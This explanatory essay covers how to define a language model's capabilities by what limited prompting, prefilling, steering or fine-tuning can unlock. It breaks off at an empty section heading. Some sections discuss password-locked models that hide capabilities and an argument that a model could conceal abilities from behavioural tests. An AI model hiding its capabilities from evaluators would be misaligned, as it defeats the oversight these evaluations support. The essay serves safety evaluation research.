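# Defining a language model's capabilities by what limited fine-tuning or prompting can unlock

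## How a language model is changed after pre-training

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions match human writing, then change it further to make it helpful, safe or good at a particular job. Testers usually judge its capabilities by its scores on sets of questions, but those scores can change a lot when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little more. Several researchers therefore define a capability by what a small change to the model or its input can unlock. Here, unlocking an ability means only raising the score, whether or not the model already had the ability.

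GSM8K is a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems, with 1,319 set aside for testing. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B on these problems. OLMo-2 1B is a small model that had not been trained as an assistant. It answered 0.23% of the problems correctly when given only the question, and did no better, at 0.08%, with a template that asked for the answer in a set format. When Hou used the same template but put three worked examples before each question, accuracy rose to 18.3% without any change to the model's weights.

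The model must already have had some mathematical skill, because three examples are far too few to teach arithmetic to a program that had none. Its failed answers also suggest this. Given only the question, it tended to keep writing without settling on an answer, and given the template without examples, it put 62.6% of its responses in the right format but got almost none of the numbers right. Hou attributes the failure on the bare question to the model not entering "answer mode" rather than to poor arithmetic. Still, 18.3% is a low score, and it depends on how the answers are generated. Hou sampled each word at random according to the model's own probabilities. On a separate set of questions with the same three examples, sampling gave about 21%, while always taking the likeliest word gave 42%. This is a single-author study of one small model, but larger models show the same pattern. In *From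 Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Gemma 2 9B improves from 50% to 76% with three examples, compared with 86.5% for the version that its developer trained to follow instructions.

An even smaller change can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the model's response and let it write the rest. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, typically a word or part of one.) For SmolLM3-3B, the two tokens were a full stop with a paragraph break, followed by "The". These tokens contain no example or instruction, but they raised accuracy on GSM8K from 7.6% to 68.0%. With "Okay" as the second token, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 85.9%. The choice of tokens matters. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Olmo-3-7B scored 42% with no fixed opening, 77%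 with the chosen one, and between 27% and 47% with ten random openings.

Without the fixed opening, SmolLM3 rarely answered GSM8K problems correctly, but it solved 54.6% of them at least once in sixteen attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. Their method failed with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, where no opening they tried raised its score above 2%. Four worked examples raised it to about 19%, so a tester who tried only openings would have underestimated what the model could do.

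Part of the gap in such comparisons can come from how answers are graded. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that common evaluation software marks some correct GSM8K answers wrong when the prompt contains no examples. Once this was corrected, worked examples mostly helped strong recent models put their answers in the expected format. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts was right, examples raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 56.7% to 73.9% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 97.7% to 93.0%.

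### Weights and pre-training

A model's weights, or parameters, are its adjustable numbers. OLMo-2 1B has about a billion. The model uses them in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns any stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token. To write, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Pre-training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values and runs through an enormous body of text, comparing the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a surprise. The training program takes a batch of text, works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in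 the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

Pre-training consists of a very large number of updates called gradient steps, and it produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training data. Base models do badly on questions given on their own because a plausible continuation of a mathematics problem, for example, might be a solution, but it might also be a second problem or a scrap of web page.

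People now use the term "base model" more loosely. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, more selective dataset, before they train the model as an assistant. Olmo 3's mid-training data include synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models. Wang and colleagues found that 83% of these traces open with "Okay". When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and retrained the model, "Chicken" also became an effective opening. So a "base" model may already have been trained on many worked solutions. Papers also differ in which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, they call the base model, so two scores for a model of the same name may not be comparable.

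### Changing the input

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only while the model is still given that text. A prompt may include an instruction, a description of the desired format, or in-context examples, which are sample questions and answers placed before the real question. Researchers call a test with no examples zero-shot and a test with several examples few-shot. The terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it with no examples, one example and a few examples.

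Prefilling, which Wang and colleagues used, is closely related to prompting. The tester writes the first tokens of the response, and the model continues from there.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training after pre-training, usually on much less data. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The loss and gradient steps are the same as in pre-training, except that the loss generally counts only the output tokens. One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. With 1,000 pairs in batches of 10, an epoch takes 100 gradient steps, and a developer may run several epochs. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests and good replies. The resulting models can answer a plain question without examples in the prompt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they do much better than base models on such zero-shot tasks.

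Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Much of a model consists of large grids of weights. For a grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin grids, A and B, and uses W + BA in place of W. If the thin grids are 8 numbers wide, together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. They can be saved as a small file, called an adapter, which anyone with the original model can attach or remove.

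In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from example answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each training step in Hou's experiments used 32 questions, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training made an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for its group of eight, and less likely if it was below.

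This procedure can stall at the start of training, because if all eight attempts fail, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from them. When the template has no examples, only 0.08% of attempts succeed, so all eight fail 99.4% of the time. With the three worked examples in the prompt, enough attempts succeeded for training to work, and sampled accuracy rose from 21–23% to 47–50% over 200 steps in two runs. Training from the bare question reached 8.9% accuracy in one run and 1.3% in another after 80 steps, depending largely on which few attempts happened to succeed early on.

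Developers use these same techniques for safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. The model may still have the information it declines to give. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that safety training can concentrate its changes in the first few tokens of the response, which is also where the two fixed tokens made a large difference to mathematics.

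Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a finished model, such as what it has absorbed about dangerous viruses. One simple method reverses the gradient steps on the unwanted material to raise the loss, while ordinary steps on other text protect the model's other abilities. Developers want a low score on the removed material afterwards, but a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge or skill is gone. OLMo-2 1B also scored low on GSM8K before it was shown three examples.

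### How large the changes are

All of these are small compared with pre-training. Olmo 3 is a useful recent example because its developers publish their data and recipes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 150 billion in mid-training. Post-training, which covers both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used 45 billion, or about one token for every 130 in pre-training.

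Changes aimed at a single task or behaviour can be far smaller still. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on 1,000 examples could make a pre-trained model follow instructions well. Each of Hou's longer reinforcement-learning runs produced roughly six million tokens, from 51,200 attempts of a little over 100 tokens each.

| Change | What it alters | Size in one example |
|---|---|---|
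| Pre-training | All weights, from random values | 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3 7B) |
| Full post-training | Weights | 45 billion tokens (Olmo 3) |
| Reinforcement learning on one task | Weights | About 6 million tokens of attempts (Hou) |
| Small supervised fine-tune | Weights | 1,000 examples (Zhou and colleagues) |
| LoRA | A small addition to frozen weights | Under 1% of the parameters (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) |
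| In-context examples | Prompt only | 3 examples (Hou) |
| Fixed opening | First words of the response | 2 tokens (Wang and colleagues) |

The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to how much it affects performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and that adding about half a kilobyte was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The units in the table also can't be easily converted into one another, since a LoRA adapter can be tiny even if it was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

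### Why safety testers ask

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help with a serious cyberattack. The model scores close to zero, so the developer reports that it lacks the capability. The developer then releases it with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. A month later, someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples and it passes the same test. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. Keeping the weights private makes this harder but does not prevent it, because customers can still write their own prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

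What went wrong depends on where the ability came from. If the model already had the capability but did not show it by default, the capability was latent, the fine-tuning elicited it, and the report was misleading from the day it appeared. If the examples supplied what the model lacked, the fine-tuning taught the capability, and the person who assembled the examples must already have had the expertise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can start from identical scores, so testing the unmodified model may not distinguish them. They expect the risks to differ, though. Eliciting a latent capability may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it, while having to teach the capability presents a higher and more predictable barrier.

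Testers can run such searches before release, and some take little compute. To choose an opening for a model, Wang and colleagues tested 20 candidates on 30 problems, sampling sixteen answers per problem for each candidate, or 9,600 short runs. They picked the opening whose answers agreed most often, so they needed no answer key. But the same search found nothing useful for Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model did respond to worked examples. A failed search therefore rules out only the kinds of change that the testers tried. Dangerous skills may also respond differently from school arithmetic, where a program can mark thousands of answers and the training data contain many worked solutions.

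## Defining a capability by what a limited change can unlock

A definition based on unlocking has to state which changes to the model count and how large they may be. An early attempt appears in an appendix to the paper on Codex, a model that OpenAI built by fine-tuning GPT models on public code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, call a model capable of a task X if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform X. They give two conditions, and meeting either one is enough:

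- Someone can make the model perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by "model surgery" (editing its internals directly), or by another technique that harnesses latent capabilities rather than adding new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and we know that it needs to do X in order to solve Y.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Codex wrote worse code than it could. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code anyway helped only a little. Because Codex scored higher after correct examples, they concluded that it was capable of better code than it wrote after buggy ones.

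That conclusion depends on how one describes the task. Buggy code in the prompt might make Codex unable to write good code that it could otherwise write. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the public code that Codex was trained on contains many similar mistakes.

Their first condition is also partly circular. A tester can check whether a fine-tune used much less data than pre-training, but must already know which capabilities were latent to check whether the fine-tune harnessed them. Codex shows why the limit on data matters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem. The code data probably taught Codex most of this skill, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 had a latent ability to program. The fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues saw no improvement from starting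 with a pre-trained language model, although training converged faster.

### When one task requires another

The second condition looks useful where a direct test fails, but using it to show that a model actually does X requires knowing how the model works inside. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly seems to be able to add single digits, even if it gets them wrong when asked directly. But it may add long numbers by a method that never produces the single-digit sums as separate results. From inputs and outputs alone, a tester can infer at most that the model computes something from which those sums follow.

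A defender of the condition can answer that this is close enough, because a model that has computed something from which X follows would probably need little further training to produce X. But the first condition already covers that case, since a prompt or a small fine-tune should bring X out. The second condition adds something only if a model can use X internally while no prompt or fine-tune gets it to report X. People have knowledge like this, such as the grammar they follow but cannot state. If a model used such knowledge to plan, it would matter for safety, and a tester would again have to look inside the model to establish that the model had it.

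### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish three ideas that are easily conflated when a model is called "capable". A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* a capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor if such a prompt exists but they don't know it. To study hidden capabilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

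Their example of a reasonable prompt asks a model to imitate a professional translator when translating single French words into English. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because the model could then succeed by looking words up. The instruction takes fewer than a hundred characters, while a dictionary of 10,000 word pairs, at 20 characters a pair, takes 200,000. Most prompts fall between these extremes. A prompt with fifty common translations might help the model use what it learned in training, or it might supply many of the test's answers, and the word "reasonable" doesn't distinguish these two cases.

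The definition also excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning could unlock. Suppose no reasonable prompt gets a model above 10% on a test, but fine-tuning on 200 examples raises it to 80%. The original model lacks the capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition but has it under the first Codex condition, provided that the examples harnessed a latent ability. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers what a customer could misuse through prompts alone, or what a misaligned model could use by itself, but not what someone with access to the weights or a fine-tuning service could easily elicit. It therefore suits a private model that customers can only prompt, but it would miss much of the risk from a model with open weights.

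### The general form

Both definitions fit a common pattern. Let M be a model and T a task. Let m be a change to the model's weights, internal activity or input, and write m(M) for the model with that change in place. Then M has capability T at level δ, relative to a class of changes C and a budget B, if

there is some m in C such that cost(m) ≤ B and score(m(M), T) ≥ δ.

The modification class C is the kinds of change allowed, such as prompts only or prompts and supervised fine-tuning. The modification budget B limits how much change is allowed. The target level δ is the score that counts as being able to do the task, and it is reachable if some allowed change attains it. In the Codex definition, C is broad, B is "much less data than pre-training", and δ is unstated. For Greenblatt and colleagues, C contains only prompts, and the budget is described only as "reasonable", without a number.

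Each part of the definition can determine whether a model counts as having a capability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It scored 9.2% when prompted for only the final answer and 64.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages the model to write out its reasoning with wording such as "Let's think step by step". They also tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The table starts from one setting and changes one part at a time.

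| Part altered | Setting | Score | Level reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GSM8K, δ = 60%, one chain-of-thought prompt | 64.4% | Yes |
| Task | MATH, a harder set of problems | 17.9% | No |
| Target level | δ = 70% | 64.4% | No |
| Modification class | Steering, with the final-answer prompt | 56.0% | No |
| Budget | No change to the final-answer prompt | 9.2% | No |

Only the last "no" is conclusive, because with a budget of zero there is nothing else to try. Each of the other three comes from a single attempt, and a better prompt might get the same model past 70%.

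How the tester scores answers can matter as much as the four parts in the table. Chen and colleagues further fine-tuned a version of Codex on standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. When they drew 100 attempts per problem and kept the one with the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%. When they counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts passed the tests, it solved 77.5%. With δ at 50%, the model has the capability only under the last method. That method is the right one if the model's user can also check every attempt automatically, as an attacker can when a working exploit is easy to recognise.

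The definition also requires one change that works across the whole task. A separate change for each question is far easier to find and shows much less, because the model's right answers can come from the person choosing the changes. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested whether adding a short prompt could make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Adding ten tokens or fewer could produce the true next token over 97% of the time in a sample of 5,000. But the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, most of which were not the true next token, could also be produced over 85% of the time.

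Even a single fixed prompt can contain the answers to a test. The answer key for 100 questions with four options each takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes, which is less than a short sentence. A tight limit on the change therefore doesn't prevent it from supplying the answers to a small test, and the final score has to come from questions that weren't used to choose the change.

Published results often leave these parts unstated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim which doesn't describe how the model was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation method affected results on certain many-step tasks much more than changing the model version did.

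### Whether a change exists and whether anyone can find it

The general form of the definition requires only that a suitable change exists, even if nobody knows it or could find it. Suppose that a model performs a task only when the prompt includes a password of eight random lower-case letters. There are 26⁸ such passwords, or about 209 billion, so a tester who tries a million of them has almost no chance of success. Whether the model counts as having the capability therefore depends on whether the definition limits the length of the change or the number of attempts to find it.

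Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, keeps these two costs apart. He defines a capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within a limit on the length of its input and a limit on the work, or computation, that it does. In one of his examples, a program has to find a hidden string of n bits by testing candidates in order. If someone gives it the first λ bits, it has to test at most

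2^(n − λ)

candidates. For a string of 20 bits, that means 1,048,576 tests without help, 1,024 with the first ten bits, and one with all twenty. Each bit of input saves half of the remaining work.

For a language model, the prompt serves as the given bits. If a tester supplies a good prompt, Sunehag counts its length against the input limit and counts the model's work in processing it, but not the effort that went into finding it. If the system under test includes a program that searches for prompts, the search counts as work. So the same successful run can count as a little work or a lot, depending on what the tester includes in the system.

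Limiting the search time has a similar effect. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input leads the model to that sentence almost surely. It notes that the set of reachable sentences shrinks when time is limited, for example to a prompt engineer's working day.

Safety testers have reason to care both whether a prompt that unlocks a capability exists and whether anyone could find it. A prompt that nobody could find in a century poses little practical danger. But users may have years to find a prompt that testers missed in the few weeks before a release, and one person who finds it can post it for everyone else. The first discovery may take a lot of effort and later uses almost none. Testers can estimate who could unlock the capability first by including the search in the budget, and how easily others could follow by counting only the finished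 change.

How hard a capability is to find also depends on which changes are allowed. Someone searching for a password gets no hint that a guess was nearly right. Fine-tuning on good examples provides feedback at every gradient step, so it can bring out a behaviour without finding the prompt that would have triggered it. Someone who can train the model may therefore easily reach a capability that someone limited to writing prompts might not find.

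### Why one success outweighs many failures

Under this definition, a model can reach a level if at least one allowed change gets it there, so a tester can prove that the level is reachable by finding one change that works. To prove that it is unreachable, the tester has to show that every allowed change fails. Sunehag draws the same contrast for computation, where one successful run puts an upper limit on the least work needed to reach a target, but a lower limit has to hold for every successful run.

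A score slightly above the threshold δ on a few dozen questions may be luck, especially if the tester tried hundreds of prompts and reported only the best result. Retesting the best prompt on new questions largely removes this problem. Even if the score holds up, the change may have taught the model the capability rather than elicited one it already had.

Failures are weaker evidence, but they can still limit how common working prompts are. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and none works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of the prompts in that collection work, because if 0.3% did, all 1,000 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). This helps predict what ordinary users will stumble on, but it is almost no help in predicting what an attacker who searches deliberately will find, and the test would miss the password in the earlier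 example. *GenCtrl* (2026) also uses samples to estimate what inputs can reach, with statistical guarantees. It found that language and image models are seldom controllable on simple tasks, where controllable means that every starting point can reach every output in a given set. This is much stricter than reaching one chosen token from one passage, so the finding doesn't contradict the high rates in *What's the Magic Word?*.

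If a model conceals its abilities, its failures are even weaker evidence that it lacks them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, considers a model that can perceive every difference between inputs that a tester can, and some that the tester cannot. If the model knows how the tester perceives the inputs, it can ignore the extra differences and give the same replies as a cruder model, so the tester cannot tell the two apart from their replies. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction but, without the model's cooperation, cannot show that it fails to draw one.

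The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which isn't enough to perform it. It also assumes that the model can produce any pattern of replies that its distinctions allow, so it shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, not that any existing model could manage it. The proof doesn't directly cover a model that the tester has retrained. If the object of study is the bare model, Mahran treats a prompt as another input but a fine-tuned model as a different agent. Fine-tuning may remove the concealment, and a few good examples often did so with password-locked models. Whether the retrained model's success is evidence about the original depends on whether being able to acquire an ability counts as having it.

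### Where recent definitions draw the line

Several recent accounts distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones, but they draw the boundary in different places. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it), so a failed performance doesn't imply that the competence is missing. The distinction matches ordinary usage, but it doesn't specify which further tests would reveal the competence. Donoway and colleagues look instead at what a model absorbs from its training data.

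Vergara-Browne and colleagues allow any program that uses the model and measure the length of the shortest one that reaches the target. They found that pre-trained models often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to perform strongly, while after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. So post-training appears to have created the capability if programs are limited to one kilobyte, but the pre-trained model already had it if they can be several gigabytes long.

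Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under their definition, a skill that appears only after fine-tuning on ten examples would count as absent, although it could count as latent under the Codex definition.

They also define a capability as present when a model's average score, across a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. This definition can disagree with the general form, which uses the best allowed change instead of the average. If half of the prompts in the range ask Qwen1.5-7B for a bare answer and half ask for step-by-step reasoning, its average on GSM8K is 36.8%. With a baseline of 50%, the capability isn't present by this definition, even though one of the two prompts reaches 64.4%. The average suits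 someone who wants to know how reliable a product will be, but the best case is more relevant for estimating what a determined person could get out of a model.

The same paper also compares a base model with its post-trained version. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability "atomic" if post-training adds almost nothing to the score, meaning the base model already had it to nearly the same degree, and non-atomic if post-training adds a lot. The result depends on the choice of questions. Post-training raises Qwen3-14B's score from 61.1% to 67.8% on one set of mathematics problems, AGIEval Math, but lowers it from 34.7% to 27.9% on another, Minerva Math. Mathematical reasoning would therefore count as non-atomic on the first set but not on the second.

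Their own experiments make the boundary even harder to draw. They classify mathematical reasoning as non-atomic because prompting alone doesn't elicit it. Yet applying a steering direction from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 14-billion-parameter base model raised its AGIEval Math score to 71.3%, above that of the post-trained version. The ability looks latent because steering worked, but the direction came from comparing the smaller model before and after post-training, so it may also have carried over some of what that training taught. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions "functionally incomplete" and suggest judging a capability by how well researchers can isolate it in the model's internal activity. Most outside auditors of private models lack the access needed to apply such a test.

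## Why an unlimited budget makes every capability present

If the modification budget has no limit, nearly every model counts as having nearly every capability. The argument for this has three premises:

- Two models with the same architecture (the same arrangement of calculations) differ only in their weights, so a large enough change to the weights turns either one into the other.
- A long enough prompt can contain the answers to any finite test, and a model that can look things up and copy them will then pass.
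- The definition requires only that a suitable change exists, whatever that change contains and whatever the model could do before.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model can do a task. A large enough edit to the weights gives the same ability to any other model with that architecture, even one whose weights are random. At 16 bits per weight, the edit takes at most 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, so a budget of that size places no limit on changes to the weights.

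Some measured budgets are this large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that the pre-trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its weights, so a program of that length could contain another full model and not use the pre-trained one at all. Shorter programs that do as well may exist, since the experiments give only an upper limit on the length needed.

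The argument shows that a suitable change to the weights exists, but not how to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied the same methods to a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained version. Much better weights exist for that architecture, since the pre-trained model has them, but training on mathematics problems alone didn't find them. The developers needed trillions of tokens of other text to find them, which someone with an unlimited budget could also supply.

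### The French dictionary

Greenblatt and colleagues rule out a dictionary as an unreasonable prompt, and this example shows how the argument works for prompts. Suppose a model knows no French but can find a word in its prompt and copy whatever is next to it. A tester gives it a 20,000-character prompt containing 1,000 French words with their English translations, at 20 characters a pair. The model then scores 100% on a test of those words, as would a spreadsheet's lookup function.

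If the tester instead draws words at random from the 10,000 most common ones, the list covers a tenth of them and the model scores about 10%. Reaching 80% would take 8,000 pairs, or 160,000 characters. The instruction to imitate a professional translator works for any number of words that the model already knows.

Picking one English word out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so specifying 1,000 arbitrary translations takes about 13,300 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43 with a program of only 3,992 bits. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The program has room for about 300 arbitrary word pairs, far too few to translate varied sentences, so most of the French must have come from the model. The program could hold more pairs if the model could already predict them well, because the model helps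 to compress the data, but then the program would add little that the model lacked.

### Networks built to be programmed by prompts

Several theorems support the claim that prompts can do almost anything, but most concern networks that nobody has trained. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single fixed-size transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt in their proof contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The instructions can make the machine move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit, or stop. The transformer carries out the program and writes down each step, so it can work out the machine's current state from its own output.

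Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer to interpret such programs. They also assume exact arithmetic, room to write out as many intermediate steps as the computation needs, and "hardmax" attention. With hardmax, each token attends only to the positions with the highest score, whereas the softmax attention in real models gives every position some weight. The theorem doesn't imply that training would produce a network like this.

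Other theorems concern soft prompts, which replace the tokens of a prompt with freely chosen lists of numbers called virtual tokens. Prefix-tuning inserts such lists at every layer. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) built a transformer in which one virtual token determines the reply to every possible one-token question. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a reply to each question. An ordinary token can select at most 10 of these, because there are only 10 tokens, but the virtual token can select any of them, because it holds ten numbers that each encode the reply to one question.

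*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a prefix on a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, is enough to approximate any continuous function. Despite the title, this holds only for some of the weights a transformer could have. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also proves universality for a transformer constructed for the purpose, and identifies tasks on which soft prompts fail with weaker transformers.

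Specially chosen weights turn out to be unnecessary for some tasks. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, used a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. They proved that, with probability 1, soft prompts can make it approximate any function in a broad class, provided that the function doesn't change too abruptly and its inputs stay within a bounded region. Each virtual token stores an input xᵢ and the function's value yᵢ at that point. For a new input x, the network outputs approximately

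Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²),

which is an average of the stored values that gives more weight to nearby points. The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The prompt is again a table of answers, with the gaps filled by averaging, and accuracy is expensive. For inputs that vary in ten dimensions, halving the bound on the error takes at least 64 times as many virtual tokens. Still, if a soft prompt can get these results from an untrained network, its existence alone is no evidence of what a model has learned.

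### Limits on changing a trained network

Prompts have much less power over a network whose weights training has already fixed. In an attention layer, each token divides its attention among the others in shares that add up to 1. Suppose a token gives 60% to one word, 30% to another and 10% to a third. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. In general,

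new share = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix).

A prefix of one virtual token can therefore only mix the layer's original output with a fixed vector. Hsu and Lai's theorem is compatible with this limit because their network receives only one token of real input, so it has no pattern of attention among input tokens to change.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained to process short lists of numbers.

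| Tasks in the original training | New target | Prefix | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% | "High accuracy" (full fine-tuning) |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four | Count how often each number occurs | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |

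The prefix selected or combined skills that the network already had, but it couldn't add the counting skill. The LoRA adapter added that skill with the same number of trainable parameters. Petrov and colleagues therefore suggest using prefixes as a diagnostic, since a model that can't be prefix-tuned for a task probably lacks one of the necessary skills.

That inference is riskier for large models. A prefix in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so it can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues also leave open how far their findings extend beyond toy problems. A prefix can also fail for a more specific reason. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt made them optimal predictors for a coin with a bias of 0.2 but not for a mixture of two coins, although some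 forms of weight tuning worked for the mixture. The prompt failed there because flips can narrow a predictor's estimate to one bias but can't split it between two separate biases.

Low-rank adapters avoid the restriction on attention, and with enough parameters they have no comparable limit. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023), Zeng and Lee proved that LoRA can turn a transformer into any other of the same size, under mild conditions on the weights. Their proof requires a rank (the width of the two thin grids) of half the embedding size (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token). For an embedding size of 4,096, the rank is 2,048, and the two thin grids together hold 2,048 × 8,192 = 16.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the 4,096 × 4,096 grid they modify. An adapter this large could replace the original weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the small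 adapters that people normally use.

Experiments on trained language models have mostly tested much weaker control. When *What's the Magic Word?* sampled target tokens uniformly instead of choosing likely ones, a separate ten-token prompt for each target could make Falcon-7B produce it in 46.43% of cases. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like that of Llama-7B, a token can carry about 15 bits, so a ten-token prompt can carry ten times the information needed to specify the target.

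Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved limits on ordinary text prompts for any fixed transformer with softmax attention. When two questions have the same length and last token, and the answer is longer than either question, a prompt that is long enough compared with the answer makes the transformer give that answer almost the same probability for both questions. This happens because the prompt takes up so much of the attention that the question hardly matters. Qiu and colleagues' network can avoid this because hardmax attention can pick out a single position however long the prompt is. So the premise that a long enough prompt can always supply the answers isn't strictly true of real transformers. But the theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular model would fail, and current models can easily handle a 1,000-word dictionary.

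### Capping the size of the change

The simplest reply to the triviality argument is to limit the budget. A limit of B bits allows fewer than 2^(B+1) different changes. There are 10,000^1,000 ways to assign one of 10,000 English words to each of 1,000 French words, which is about 2^13,288. With 4,000 bits, a tester can make a given model reproduce only a tiny fraction of these dictionaries. If the model translates all 1,000 words correctly, some of the French was almost certainly already in the model. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of count to prove that, for any transformer, there are answers that no much shorter prompt can produce.

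A cap prevents a tester from replacing the model or listing every answer, but someone has to choose its size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to set it and instead report the best score at each program length. Any useful cap would also leave room to teach the model many abilities. For example, "Replace each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet" takes fewer than 70 characters and could teach a capable model a cipher it had never seen.

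### Forbidding changes that contain the answer

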